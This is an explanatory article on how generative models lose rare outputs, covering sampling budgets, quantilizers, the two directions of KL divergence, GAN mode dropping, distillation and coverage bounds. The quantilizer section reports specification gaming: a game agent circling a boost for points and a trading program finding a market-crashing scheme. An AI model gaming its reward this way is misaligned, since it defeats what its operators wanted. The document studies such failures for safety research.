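# Erosion of distribution tails in learned generative models

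## Rare outputs, and why selecting the best sample depends on them

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and then produces new examples of the same kind, such as sentences, pictures, proofs or moves in a game. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are generative models of text. A generative model learns a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every output the model could produce, with the probabilities adding up to 1. To answer a request, the program draws one output at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling.

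Researchers have found at several stages of training that generative models give rare outputs less probability than the source they learned from does. This tail erosion bears on the AI safety question of whether a system that imitates people can produce work that very few people could, if its operators keep only its better outputs.

The best sample found depends on what the model's distribution contains and how hard the operators search it. The base distribution is the one samples come from before anyone selects among them. Here it is usually a human prior, a learned model of what people write and do. A distribution's tail consists of its individually improbable outputs.

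### Most sentences are rare

In language, the tail of a distribution holds much of the probability, even though the word "tail" suggests something thin. Suppose one stock phrase has a probability of 10%, and nine million other sentences each have a probability of one in ten million. Any particular one of the nine million is very unlikely to turn up, but together they account for nine draws out of ten.

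*Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) points out that the great majority of sentences in any collection of text occur in it only once. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) describe the same fact using the probability that the next sentence will be new after N sentences have been seen. For natural language, they expect this probability to stay above zero even for samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text available for training.

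The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so they trained a model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute every probability exactly. Even ordinary sentences could have very low probabilities in that language. The question "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of about one in 36 million, and a somewhat longer sentence about a man excited to have the opportunity to help some people had a probability of about one in six trillion.

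Rarity alone doesn't show whether an output is good or bad. LeBrun and colleagues compare a sentence about a Montreal pond full of Diet Coke with a string of half-invented words. Probably nobody had written either before, so both would have a count of zero in any collection of English, but most readers would agree that the pond sentence is far more probable. A good model has to get such differences right for sentences it has never seen.

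A theorem may have thousands of correct proofs, counting differences in wording, and each may be extremely rare. Someone who wants a proof cares about the sum of their probabilities, which is the chance that a single sample is a correct proof. From here on, p stands for the chance that a single sample is good, whatever "good" means for the task.

Counts of word sequences give an early hint that models and people use the tail differently. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill and Elazar (2024) measured how many of the sequences in a text were absent from the model's training data. Model text was less novel than human text for sequences of more than four words, and more novel for shorter ones. Larger models produced less novel text. This is only a hint, because reusing long phrases is not the same as giving rare outputs too little probability.

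### How many samples it takes

Suppose each sample is good with probability p, independently of the others. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and n samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one good output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is one in a thousand, a hundred samples give a 9.5% chance of at least one hit, a thousand give 63%, and three thousand give 95%. In general, about 3/p samples are enough for a 95% chance. This is because the chance of no hits in n samples, (1 − p)^n, is at most e^(−pn), which is e^(−3), or just under 5%, when n is 3/p. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the same fact in a proof, for an output whose probability is at least 3/N.

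If training cuts p by a factor of ten, to one in ten thousand, the same three thousand samples have only a 26% chance of including the output, and getting back to 95% takes thirty thousand. In this simplest case of tail erosion, the model can still produce the output, but finding it takes ten times as many samples.

A typical language model gives every possible sequence of words a probability above zero, so with unlimited samples it would eventually produce anything, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) observe in *Large Language Monkeys*. But experiments have finite budgets, which limits how low a success rate they can measure. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) warns that with n samples per problem, a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. To measure lower rates, the researchers drew at least 16,384 samples per problem from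 each model. They collected about 400 million samples across one set of mathematics problems and still thought that more would have helped.

The standard measure for such experiments is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. For one problem, it is the formula above with k in place of n. Since p is unknown, experimenters estimate pass@k by drawing a larger number of answers, N, and counting the correct ones. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer. For example, if one of ten answers drawn is correct and k is five, half of the groups contain it. Finally, they average the estimates over all the problems.

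The average chance of success per sample can hide large differences between problems. Brown and colleagues gave competitive programming problems to Gemma-2B, a small model from Google. A single sample solved 0.02% of them on average, and 10,000 samples per problem solved 7.1%. The paper presents this more than 300-fold improvement as a success for repeated sampling. But if every problem had had the same 0.02% chance per sample, then by the formula, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86%. The real probabilities must have been very uneven, with a few problems solvable in 10,000 samples and most having a chance per sample far below the average. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

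Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer. A machine can often check computer programs and formal proofs. For other outputs, operators need another way to choose, and a common one is best-of-N, which means drawing N samples, scoring each, and keeping the one that scores highest. If the score were perfect, best-of-N would succeed exactly as often as pass@k with k = N, but scores are seldom perfect. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share that the best of their ordinary selection methods got right rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

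Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, however high the output scores. This is because the winner has to be among the N samples, and the chance that N samples include a given output is at most N times its probability. The bound also follows from an exact formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). If no two outputs tie, an output's probability under best-of-N is the chance that all N samples score no higher than that output, minus the chance that they all score strictly lower.

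Beirami and colleagues also give a toy example with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^N. Ten samples make this almost certain, and a million more add almost nothing, because the base distribution contains no better output.

### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

The usual reason not to search as hard as possible for high-scoring outputs is that the score doesn't quite measure what the operators want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled over a single boost forever to collect them and never finished the race. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which tracks an aim well enough in ordinary cases tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure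 hard.

Mild optimization means choosing a better than typical output while limiting how hard one searches for the best. In a research agenda, Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe the intuition as wanting an AI system to "not try so hard." In their example, a system is told to make just 1,000 paperclips. Even though the goal sounds modest, a system that optimizes hard could spend all its resources on making sure that it had made 1,000.

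One older idea is to accept any plan that clears a threshold, but an extreme plan also clears it and may be the first one the system considers. Jessica Taylor presented an alternative, the quantilizer, at a 2016 workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a score. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and approaches an ordinary maximizer as q shrinks towards zero.

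MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, suggests human actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take them, as one possible base distribution. The system would then be a compromise between a person and a maximizer. A program told to make money on the stock market might find a scheme that also crashes the market. People rarely do such things, so a quantilizer would rarely pick the scheme, even if nobody had thought to penalize a crash in the score.

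The guarantee behind this takes only a few steps to derive:

1. Rank all outputs by score, and go down the list from the top until the outputs passed have a total probability of q under the base distribution.
2. Discard everything below that line.
3. The probabilities of the outputs that remain add up to q. To make them add up to 1 again, divide each by q.

An output above the line with base probability D has probability D/q, and an output below the line has probability zero. If the line cuts through an output, only the part of its probability above the line counts, so it ends up with less than D/q. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

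With q = 0.1 and a base distribution of 1,000 equally likely plans, the quantilizer discards the 900 lowest-scoring plans and chooses among the other 100, each of which now has a probability of 1%. If the highest-scoring plan is actually disastrous, a maximizer picks it every time, the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time, and plain imitation picks it 0.1% of the time.

The same limit applies to expected harm. The quantilizer produces any given output at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. This means at most ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The operators do not have to know which outputs are harmful, but they do need the base distribution to be quite safe. According to Taylor's agenda, the main difficulty is finding a distribution whose top 1% will probably solve the task and whose ordinary samples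 are still safe.

Carey finds other limits to the guarantee, which is useful if the score errs by rating outputs too highly. If the score rates them too low, either pure imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has one. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with a deliberately faulty score. In one, the program was supposed to make a robot move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so the full optimizer leaned and fell over. Quantilizers beat the full optimizer in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better in the robot game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The experiments are small, but they suggest that avoiding disaster is easier than doing much better than the people being imitated.

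Operators will be tempted to lower q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to a knob. Turning the knob seems to improve performance but increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly all at once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where that failure will occur, because this would require a mathematical statement of the true goal. It concludes that optimization needs a limit on principle.

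But the 1/q bound applies to good outputs as much as to bad ones. According to MIRI's summary, avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits of very capable AI along with the risks. If a brilliant idea has a probability of one in a million under the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer produces it at most once in 100,000 tries. Making it likely would require a q of about one in a million, which would raise the bound on expected harm to a million times that of the base distribution. The same tradeoff applies to best-of-N, with N in place of 1/q.

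Tail erosion further reduces the quantilizer's chance of producing a rare output, by the same factor as it reduces the model's probability of that output. If training has reduced the brilliant idea's probability to one in a hundred million, the 0.1-quantilizer's chance of producing it drops to one in ten million.

Some people in AI safety conclude from this that a system that imitates human researchers may be unable to produce exceptional research safely. Such a system seems fairly safe when selection among its outputs is mild. But exceptional research is rare even among human researchers, and a learned model may have made it rarer still. Mild selection would then almost never produce any, and selection strong enough to produce it would give up the safety that mild selection was meant to provide.

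## Training objectives that cover a distribution and objectives that seek its peaks

Whether a generative model keeps the rare behaviour of its source depends partly on its training objective, the measure of error that training tries to lower. This is often a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order in which the two are compared. One order penalises a model most for leaving out something that occurs in the source, and the other for producing something that doesn't.

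### The two directions of KL divergence

Write T(x) for the probability of an output x under the target distribution, and M(x) for its probability under the model. Then:

- Forward KL is the sum, over all outputs, of T(x) × log(T(x)/M(x)).
- Reverse KL is the sum, over all outputs, of M(x) × log(M(x)/T(x)).

Each output contributes one term to forward KL. Suppose the target produces some output 5% of the time. If the model does too, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the output adds nothing. If the model produces it only 0.5% of the time, the term is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12. At one in a million the term is about 0.54, and it grows without limit as M(x) approaches zero. But an output that the target never produces adds nothing to forward KL, however often the model produces it. Such an output raises forward KL only indirectly, by leaving the model less probability for everything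 else.

Reverse KL swaps the roles of the model and the target, so an output that the model never produces adds nothing to the divergence, even if it is common in the target. If the model produces an output 5% of the time and the target produces it one time in a million, that output adds 0.54, and this term grows without limit as T(x) approaches zero.

Researchers call a peak of a distribution a mode, so they describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. These labels are harder to apply to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues, the reward also shapes the target distribution.

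Language models first learn by maximum likelihood, which means raising the probability the model gives to real text. This is the same as minimizing forward KL, because the average of −log M(x) over real text equals forward KL plus a constant that the model can't change. Maximum likelihood needs only examples from the target, while reverse KL needs T(x) itself, which is unknown for human text. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) points out that this rules out reverse KL for training on text. Reverse KL can be used when the target is another model, because a program can read that model's probabilities directly.

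Even forward KL only weakly penalizes a model for making very rare outputs rarer. Suppose a group of outputs has a total probability of one in a million, and a model makes the whole group ten times rarer. Forward KL rises by about 1.4 millionths, only about twice the rise in reverse KL, which is about 0.7 millionths. If the model drops the group entirely, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises by only one millionth.

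### A large peak and a small one

In one example, the target distribution has two bell-shaped peaks, each with a standard deviation of 1, centred ten units apart. The large peak holds 95% of the probability and the small one 5%. The model is a single bell curve, and training adjusts only its centre and width.

Under forward KL, the best single curve has the same mean and variance as the target. Its centre is therefore half a unit from the centre of the large peak, and its standard deviation is about 2.4, wide enough to reach a little way into the small peak. Under reverse KL, the best curve almost exactly matches the large peak and does not cover the small one. In the table, "near the small peak" means within three units of its centre, and the gap is the region between the two peaks where the target has almost no probability.

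| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Samples near the small peak | Samples in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Wide curve (best forward KL) | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.3% | 15% |
| Narrow curve (best reverse KL) | 2.30 | 0.05 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.1% |

Under reverse KL, the penalty for ignoring the small peak is only about 0.05. The narrow curve is too high by a factor of 1/0.95 everywhere on the large peak, and the penalty is the logarithm of that factor. It is smaller still for rarer peaks.

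By the 3/p rule, getting at least one sample near the small peak with 95% probability takes about 60 draws from the target, about 900 from the wide curve and more than two trillion from the narrow one. The wide curve still makes the small peak about fifteen times rarer than it should be, so a covering objective doesn't prevent tail erosion when the model is too simple. The wide curve also puts 15% of its samples in the gap. If those samples are errors, someone who looks at one sample at a time will prefer the narrow curve.

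A single curve on the small peak would have a reverse KL of 3.0, much worse than 0.05. But shifting the curve slightly in either direction would raise the reverse KL further, so training that started nearby could get stuck there. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a guide to adversarial networks, makes this point with a similar pair of peaks.

### When the direction makes no difference

If the model can represent both peaks, forward and reverse KL no longer conflict. Both are zero when the model matches the target exactly and positive otherwise, so the same model minimizes both. They also nearly agree when the model is close to the target. If the target gives the two peaks 95% and 5% and the model gives them 94% and 6%, forward KL is 0.00094 and reverse KL is 0.00099. Zucchet and Linderman prove more generally that when a model is close to its target, both directions change it in almost the same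 way at each step of training.

They also tested a tiny artificial language model that had to learn a separate distribution for each context. They measured the entropy of its output, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. With few contexts, the model matched its target whether it was trained with forward or reverse KL. With more contexts than it could fit, forward KL left its entropy above the target's, and reverse KL usually left it below. With very many contexts or very spread-out targets, reverse KL also left entropy above the target's. So reverse KL does not always narrow a model, although in their experiments with real language models it never raised average entropy above the target's.

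Forward and reverse KL can also give different results when training is slow. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) fitted a target using a model with a free parameter for every output, so capacity was not a limitation. With 1,000 possible outputs, both directions reached similar solutions after 300 rounds of training. With 50,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, reverse KL was much closer to the target than forward KL after the same number of rounds, because it had quickly removed probability from the tail and concentrated on the common outputs.

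Mode-seeking therefore matters only when something keeps the model from matching its target, such as too little capacity, data or training.

### How adversarial networks dropped modes

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a historical example of how training can fail in a model with enough capacity. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator estimates whether a picture is real or generated. Training makes the discriminator better at telling real pictures from generated ones, and the generator better at producing pictures that the discriminator misjudges. In theory, if both networks could represent any function, the only solution would be a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly.

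In practice, many generators produced only a few kinds of picture. Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) counted them in *VEEGAN*, using a test adapted from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). Each training picture combined three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gave 1,000 equally common combinations. The researchers drew 26,000 pictures from each trained generator and used a separate classifier to read the digits. A perfect generator would produce each combination about 26 times and almost certainly miss none. A standard GAN design called DCGAN produced 99 of the 1,000 combinations on average, and the researchers' improved method produced 150.

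Many people had supposed that GANs produced few kinds of picture because their objective resembles reverse KL. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* gives two reasons to doubt this. GANs trained to minimize forward KL also produced few kinds of picture, and reverse KL favours as many peaks as the model can represent, whereas GANs often captured fewer. The tutorial attributes the problem to a defect in the training procedure. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the defect might arise because the generator gets all its information about the data through the discriminator. If the discriminator's estimates don't change when a kind of picture is missing, training doesn't push the generator to add it.

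*PacGAN* (2017) supports this explanation with a simple change: the discriminator judges two pictures together, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect. With that change, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations in each of ten trials, while an ordinary DCGAN in the same study averaged 79. The generator was evidently capable of producing all the modes, but ordinary training had failed to find them. The counts depend heavily on the set-up, and according to the study, ordinary GANs can also recover all 1,000 if the discriminator is large enough.

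### Measuring quality and coverage separately

In another test, Srivastava and colleagues used a target made of eight small clusters of points arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN placed 99.3% of its points close to the centre of a cluster, but always the same cluster. Their own method reached all eight clusters, but only 52.9% of its points were close to a centre. Anyone checking points one by one would therefore have rated the ordinary GAN far higher.

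Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, proposed two measures because a single score can't show whether a model produces bad samples or leaves good ones out. Precision measures how much of the model's output looks like the real data, and recall measures how much of the real data the model can produce. To calculate them, a program commonly draws a sphere around each real picture, in a space where similar pictures lie close together. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. For recall, the program draws the spheres around the generated pictures instead and finds the share of real pictures that fall inside them.

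*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists precision and recall for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BigGAN-deep, an older GAN, has the highest precision, 0.87, but by far the lowest recall, 0.28, so a ranking by precision alone would put the model with the worst coverage first. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model that makes pictures by removing noise in many steps, has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.57.

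A model's average quality can rise because its coverage of the distribution falls. For example, a model might produce 95% ordinary pictures, of which 99% are good, and 5% unusual ones, of which 60% are good. Overall, 97% of its pictures would be good. If it stopped making unusual pictures, that figure would rise to 99%, but the good unusual pictures would be lost too.

Recall measures whether something in the model's output resembles a real picture, but not how often the model produces such pictures. If a kind of picture falls from 1% of the output to 0.1%, a test with 50,000 samples will still contain about 50 of them, and recall may hardly change. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a later pair of measures, density and coverage, that researchers designed to be more reliable. Density counts how many spheres contain a generated picture, rather than checking only whether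 any does.

### Distilling large models into small ones

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. At each step of a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step. Developers usually combine this with reverse KL.

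*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that a small student often can't match everything its teacher does, and that reverse KL lets it concentrate on what it can represent. In an experiment in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), on-policy training of a small student collapsed under forward KL but stayed stable under reverse KL, which gave the best results on competition mathematics.

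When Luong and colleagues distilled a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters into one with 4 billion, the student trained with reverse KL scored 27.3 on overlap with reference answers, averaged over five tests, and the one trained with forward KL scored 25.7. But in their comparison of diversity, the share of word pairs that were not repeats was lower under reverse KL, at 0.600, than under forward KL, at 0.755. The student's average confidence in its predictions was 0.75 under forward KL and 0.91 under reverse KL, higher than the teacher's. Another measure of diversity, based on how closely the outputs resemble one another, was nearly the same under both.

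Their analysis gives two reasons for the narrowing. First, reverse KL multiplies the correction to each token by the student's own probability for it, so a token that the student has almost dropped gets almost no correction. If the teacher gives a token 1% and the student gives it 0.001%, and the two otherwise roughly agree, the upward push is more than a hundred times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL. Second, part of reverse KL measures how badly the student ranks the alternatives to a given token, multiplied by the total probability it gives them. The student can shrink this part either by learning the alternatives properly or by becoming more certain of that token.

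On-policy distillation changes the source of the training text as well as the direction of KL, so the source might also matter. Zucchet and Linderman varied the two separately while training a small Qwen3 student on mathematics. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model wrote the text. Training on text written by the student raised entropy slightly, but the direction of KL had two to three times as large an effect.

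A student's entropy may fall because it has stopped making mistakes, so lower entropy isn't necessarily a loss. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) looked at both entropy and correct answers. In solutions to competition problems, the teacher spread its probability over several continuations at 18.5% of its tokens, compared with 6.8% for a student distilled with reverse KL.

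They also compared on-policy students with students trained on the teacher's text under forward KL. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the average accuracy of a single answer over six mathematics tests was 41.5% for the on-policy student and 36.6% for the student trained on the teacher's text. With eight attempts per problem, the on-policy student solved slightly fewer problems at least once, an average of 56.7% against 58.0%, and was behind on five of the six tests.

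This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the students learned from different text and the two smaller students showed no such reversal. In a comparison on a 1.7-billion-parameter student that changed only the direction of KL, each direction scored higher on two of four tests with eight attempts. The clearest gain came from adding forward KL only where the teacher was uncertain, which raised the largest student's eight-attempt score by about five percentage points and its single-answer accuracy by nearly two.

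The choice of score can favour either forward or reverse KL. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student trained with forward KL predicted real text with an average error of 2.42, compared with 2.70 for one trained with reverse KL, and the paper recommends forward KL. But prediction error on real text is itself a forward measure, so it penalizes missing outputs heavily, while scores for single answers mostly reward precision.

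Narrowing can compound when a model serves as its own teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model after it has seen a correct solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found that self-distillation matched or beat reinforcement learning on average performance, but extra attempts no longer solved many new problems. The paper attributes this to the teacher favouring answers related to the solution it has seen, which makes already common approaches more common. When Zucchet and Linderman used reverse KL for self-distillation, entropy collapsed because each new teacher inherited the previous student's narrowing.

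Forward KL doesn't help if the teacher's output is already narrow. In *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, Cha and Cho (2025) treated a 1.7-billion-parameter language model as the true source and trained a smaller teacher on its text. They then lowered the teacher's sampling temperature, which makes likely words likelier and unlikely ones rarer, and trained a still smaller student on the teacher's text by maximum likelihood.

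Precision here is the average log-probability that the original model gives to the student's text, and recall is the average log-probability that the student gives to the original model's text. Values closer to zero are better. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 improved precision from −4.52 to −0.79 and worsened recall from −4.05 to −4.35. The student's objective was mode-covering throughout, but the text it learned from had already lost part of the tail. Any finite collection of human writing also lacks part of the tail.

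## How language models trained on text estimate rare sequences

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It learns by maximum likelihood, a mode-covering objective, yet base models in controlled experiments underestimate the probability of rare sentences. A theory published in 2025 suggests that drawing many samples may still produce most of what these models underestimate, but not things that hardly occur in the training data.

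### A language with known probabilities

Neural networks predict rare words better than the models they replaced. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) compared an LSTM, a neural network that processes text in order, with a model that counts short sequences of words. The LSTM predicted words better at every frequency, and rare words much better. Its estimates may still be far from the true probabilities of human writing, which nobody knows.

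LeBrun and colleagues avoided this problem by using the artificial language, which consisted of GPT2-medium's output. They trained new models, an LSTM and several sizes of GPT-2, on a million sentences from this language. They then drew another 500,000 sentences as a test and calculated each one's probability under the language and under each new model.

As before, T(x) is the target's probability for a sentence x, and M(x) is the model's. The error for x is log M(x) − log T(x), so an error of −2.3 means that the model gives the sentence a tenth of its target probability. Most test sentences had negative errors, and the errors were worse for rarer sentences.

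The average error over sentences drawn from the target distribution is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so any model that doesn't match the target exactly must underestimate the probability of the target's sentences on average. The errors also grew with rarity, which this identity doesn't imply. Sentence length explains part of that growth, because long sentences tend to be rare and small errors at each token add up, but the errors grew faster than length alone would predict.

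After about five passes through its training set, GPT2-medium gave those sentences almost exactly their true probabilities, whether they were rare or common. But it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences, and the gap between rare and common ones stayed about the same. The researchers therefore trained models on 30 million sentences, using 500,000 fresh ones at a time. The errors shrank at first, then levelled off above zero.

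The paper shows the errors as graphs, but the perplexities it lists indicate their rough size. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log M per token, so lower values mean better predictions. On new sentences, GPT2-medium had a perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million sentences and 21.6 after 30 million. For a sentence of 20 tokens, this changes the probability by a factor of (25.4/21.6)^20, or about 26. Since even the better model underestimates on average, the weaker one must have given a typical 20-token sentence a probability at least 26 times too low.

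The LSTM did much worse, with a perplexity of 36.5 after training on a million sentences and still 35.0 after 30 million. By the same calculation, even the LSTM trained on 30 million sentences gave a typical 20-token sentence a probability at least 15,000 times too low. The type of network evidently mattered far more here than the amount of data.

### Where the missing probability went

Probabilities add up to 1, so a model that gives real sentences too little probability must give other strings too much. LeBrun and colleagues found that the missing probability had not gone to common sentences. They then made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model's probabilities were about right for lightly edited sentences but too high for heavily edited ones and for strings of random tokens.

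Word strings that aren't good sentences vastly outnumber those that are. In *Linguistic Productivity, Compositionality, and Incremental Processing*, O'Donnell (2023) estimates that there are probably billions of easily understood ten-word sentences, but that the number of possible ten-word strings could easily exceed 10^30. If ten billion are good sentences, there are 10^20 other strings for each one, so even a tiny excess in the probability a model assigns to each bad string adds up.

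O'Donnell describes the models as "too productive", meaning that they spread probability too evenly and don't separate unlikely sentences from strings that should be almost impossible. This tail erosion differs from the narrowing under reverse KL, which makes a model favour common outputs over rare ones. These models gave nonsense some of the probability that should have gone to real sentences, so anyone selecting among their samples has more bad ones to reject.

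The same pattern appeared when LeBrun and colleagues made four versions of the target language that spread probability over more or fewer sentences. Models underestimated sentence probabilities most in the versions that spread it over fewer. The results also held when the new models started from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2 instead of from random settings.

LeBrun and colleagues expect their test to be easier than learning real language, because natural language probably has more structure than this artificial one and because the GPT2-medium models were learning from a model with the same architecture. If so, the errors on human text could be larger.

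Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, also trained models on text from a source with known probabilities, and the models trained by maximum likelihood again assigned too much probability to corrupted text. They suggest that this happens because examples to which the model assigns almost no probability cause very large corrections, so the model covers every odd example by spreading probability over regions where no real text lies.

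Their remedy gives less weight in training to tokens that have a low probability under the model. A token with probability p gets a weight of p/(γ + (1 − γ)p), where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, a token at 50% has a weight of 0.91 and a token at 0.1% has a weight of 0.01, unless a minimum weight applies. They report less overestimation of bad text and no loss of diversity. But excellent, unusual sentences also contain low-probability tokens, and the formula reduces the weight of those tokens just as it does for noise.

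### Evidence from larger models

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. The closest evidence from larger models comes from *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), which tested base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Because the tests used real text, the paper had to use an indirect measure, comparing the entropy of a model's own output with its log loss, the average of −log M per token on human text. The two would be equal if a model matched human writing exactly.

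The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human versions stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising, making it less and less predictable compared with human text.

On ordinary text, excess entropy fell only slowly with model size, roughly as size to the power −0.13 in the newer model families. By the paper's calculation, cutting the excess tenfold would take ten billion times as much data if the exponent were −0.10. The excess fell faster on code, with an exponent of about −0.35, which by the same calculation would require about 700 times as much data.

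Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. The chance of generating a word that occurred only once in m training words falls as m^(1/α − 1). For code, α was about 1.5, so the chance falls as one over the cube root of m. For ordinary text, α was close to 1, and the chance barely falls because more data keeps adding new words that occur only once. In this simplified model, generating one of these poorly learned words ruins everything that follows.

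Excess entropy doesn't measure how much probability a model gives to rare but good text. It is consistent with the finding that models give too much probability to bad continuations, but it doesn't replicate the finding that they underestimate rarer sentences more severely.

### How much underestimation best-of-N can tolerate

Someone who draws a thousand samples can afford to have a useful output made ten times too rare, provided that it was common enough to begin with. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, therefore look at how many outputs a model underestimates by more than a given factor. Their coverage profile is

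Cov_N = the probability that T(x)/M(x) ≥ N, for an output x drawn from the target.

Despite its name, the profile measures failure, so lower values are better. If Cov_1000 is 2%, the model underestimates the probability of 2% of the source's samples by a factor of at least 1,000. In terms of the artificial-language experiment, Cov_N is the share of test sentences with an error of −log N or worse. Forward KL averages the same errors, so a few extreme ones can make it very large while the profile stays small.

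A good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well. Suppose that every question has one correct answer, and compare the model with an ideal source that always gives it. T(x) is then 1, so a question counts towards Cov_N if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/N or less. If a question counts, N/10 samples will include the answer at most 10% of the time. Otherwise, 3N samples will include it at least 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with about N samples and a reliable score, best-of-N falls short of the source by roughly Cov_N.

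Human text is an imperfect source. Suppose 10% of its outputs are correct and Cov_100 is 2%. In the worst case, the 2% that the model makes at least 100 times too rare are all correct, which leaves 8% that are correct and less than 100 times too rare. The model's chance of a correct sample is then at least 0.08/100, or one in 1,250, so 3,750 samples are enough for a 95% chance of at least one correct output. But if only 1% of the source's outputs are correct, the underestimated 2% could include all of them, and the profile gives no guarantee of a correct sample, however many are drawn. The model therefore needs a better profile when correct outputs are rarer in the source.

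### Why coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy

Developers usually track base models by their cross-entropy, the average of −log M(x) on real text, which rises and falls with forward KL. A low KL limits the profile, since Cov_N can be at most KL/(log N − 1 + 1/N), but the KL for a whole text generally grows with its length. At a KL of 0.01 per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has a KL of 10, and the limit on Cov_N falls to 10% only when N reaches about 10^44.

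A small calculation illustrates why maximum likelihood does much better than this limit suggests. Suppose that 1% of a source's outputs belong to a rare group, and that a candidate model assigns each output in that group a thousandth of its true probability. About 1,000 of 100,000 training examples come from the group. The candidate's log-probability on each is 6.9 lower than under the true distribution, for a total loss of about 6,900.

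Giving the saved probability to the other 99% of outputs raises the candidate's log-likelihood by only about 0.01 on each of 99,000 examples, or 990 in total. The true distribution fits the data far better, so the candidate won't maximize the likelihood if the true distribution is available. A candidate with a more severe omission would fit even worse.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues extends this reasoning to whole classes of models, some of which might fit the training data by luck. For n training examples, and with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it bounds the profile by

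Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) × [log C(ε)/n + ε] + [log C(c log N) + log(1/δ)]/n.

Here C(a), a measure of the class's variety, is the number of reference models needed for every model in the class to have log-probabilities within a of one of them on every output. The sign ≲ omits a constant factor, c is a small constant, and ε is the positive value that makes the bound smallest. The first part of the bound shrinks as N grows because more severe omissions reduce likelihood more. The second part measures variety coarsely, so only large differences between models affect it. Output length does not appear explicitly in either part, though C can depend on it. For a simple type of language model with d adjustable numbers, the bound is roughly d/n and depends on length only logarithmically.

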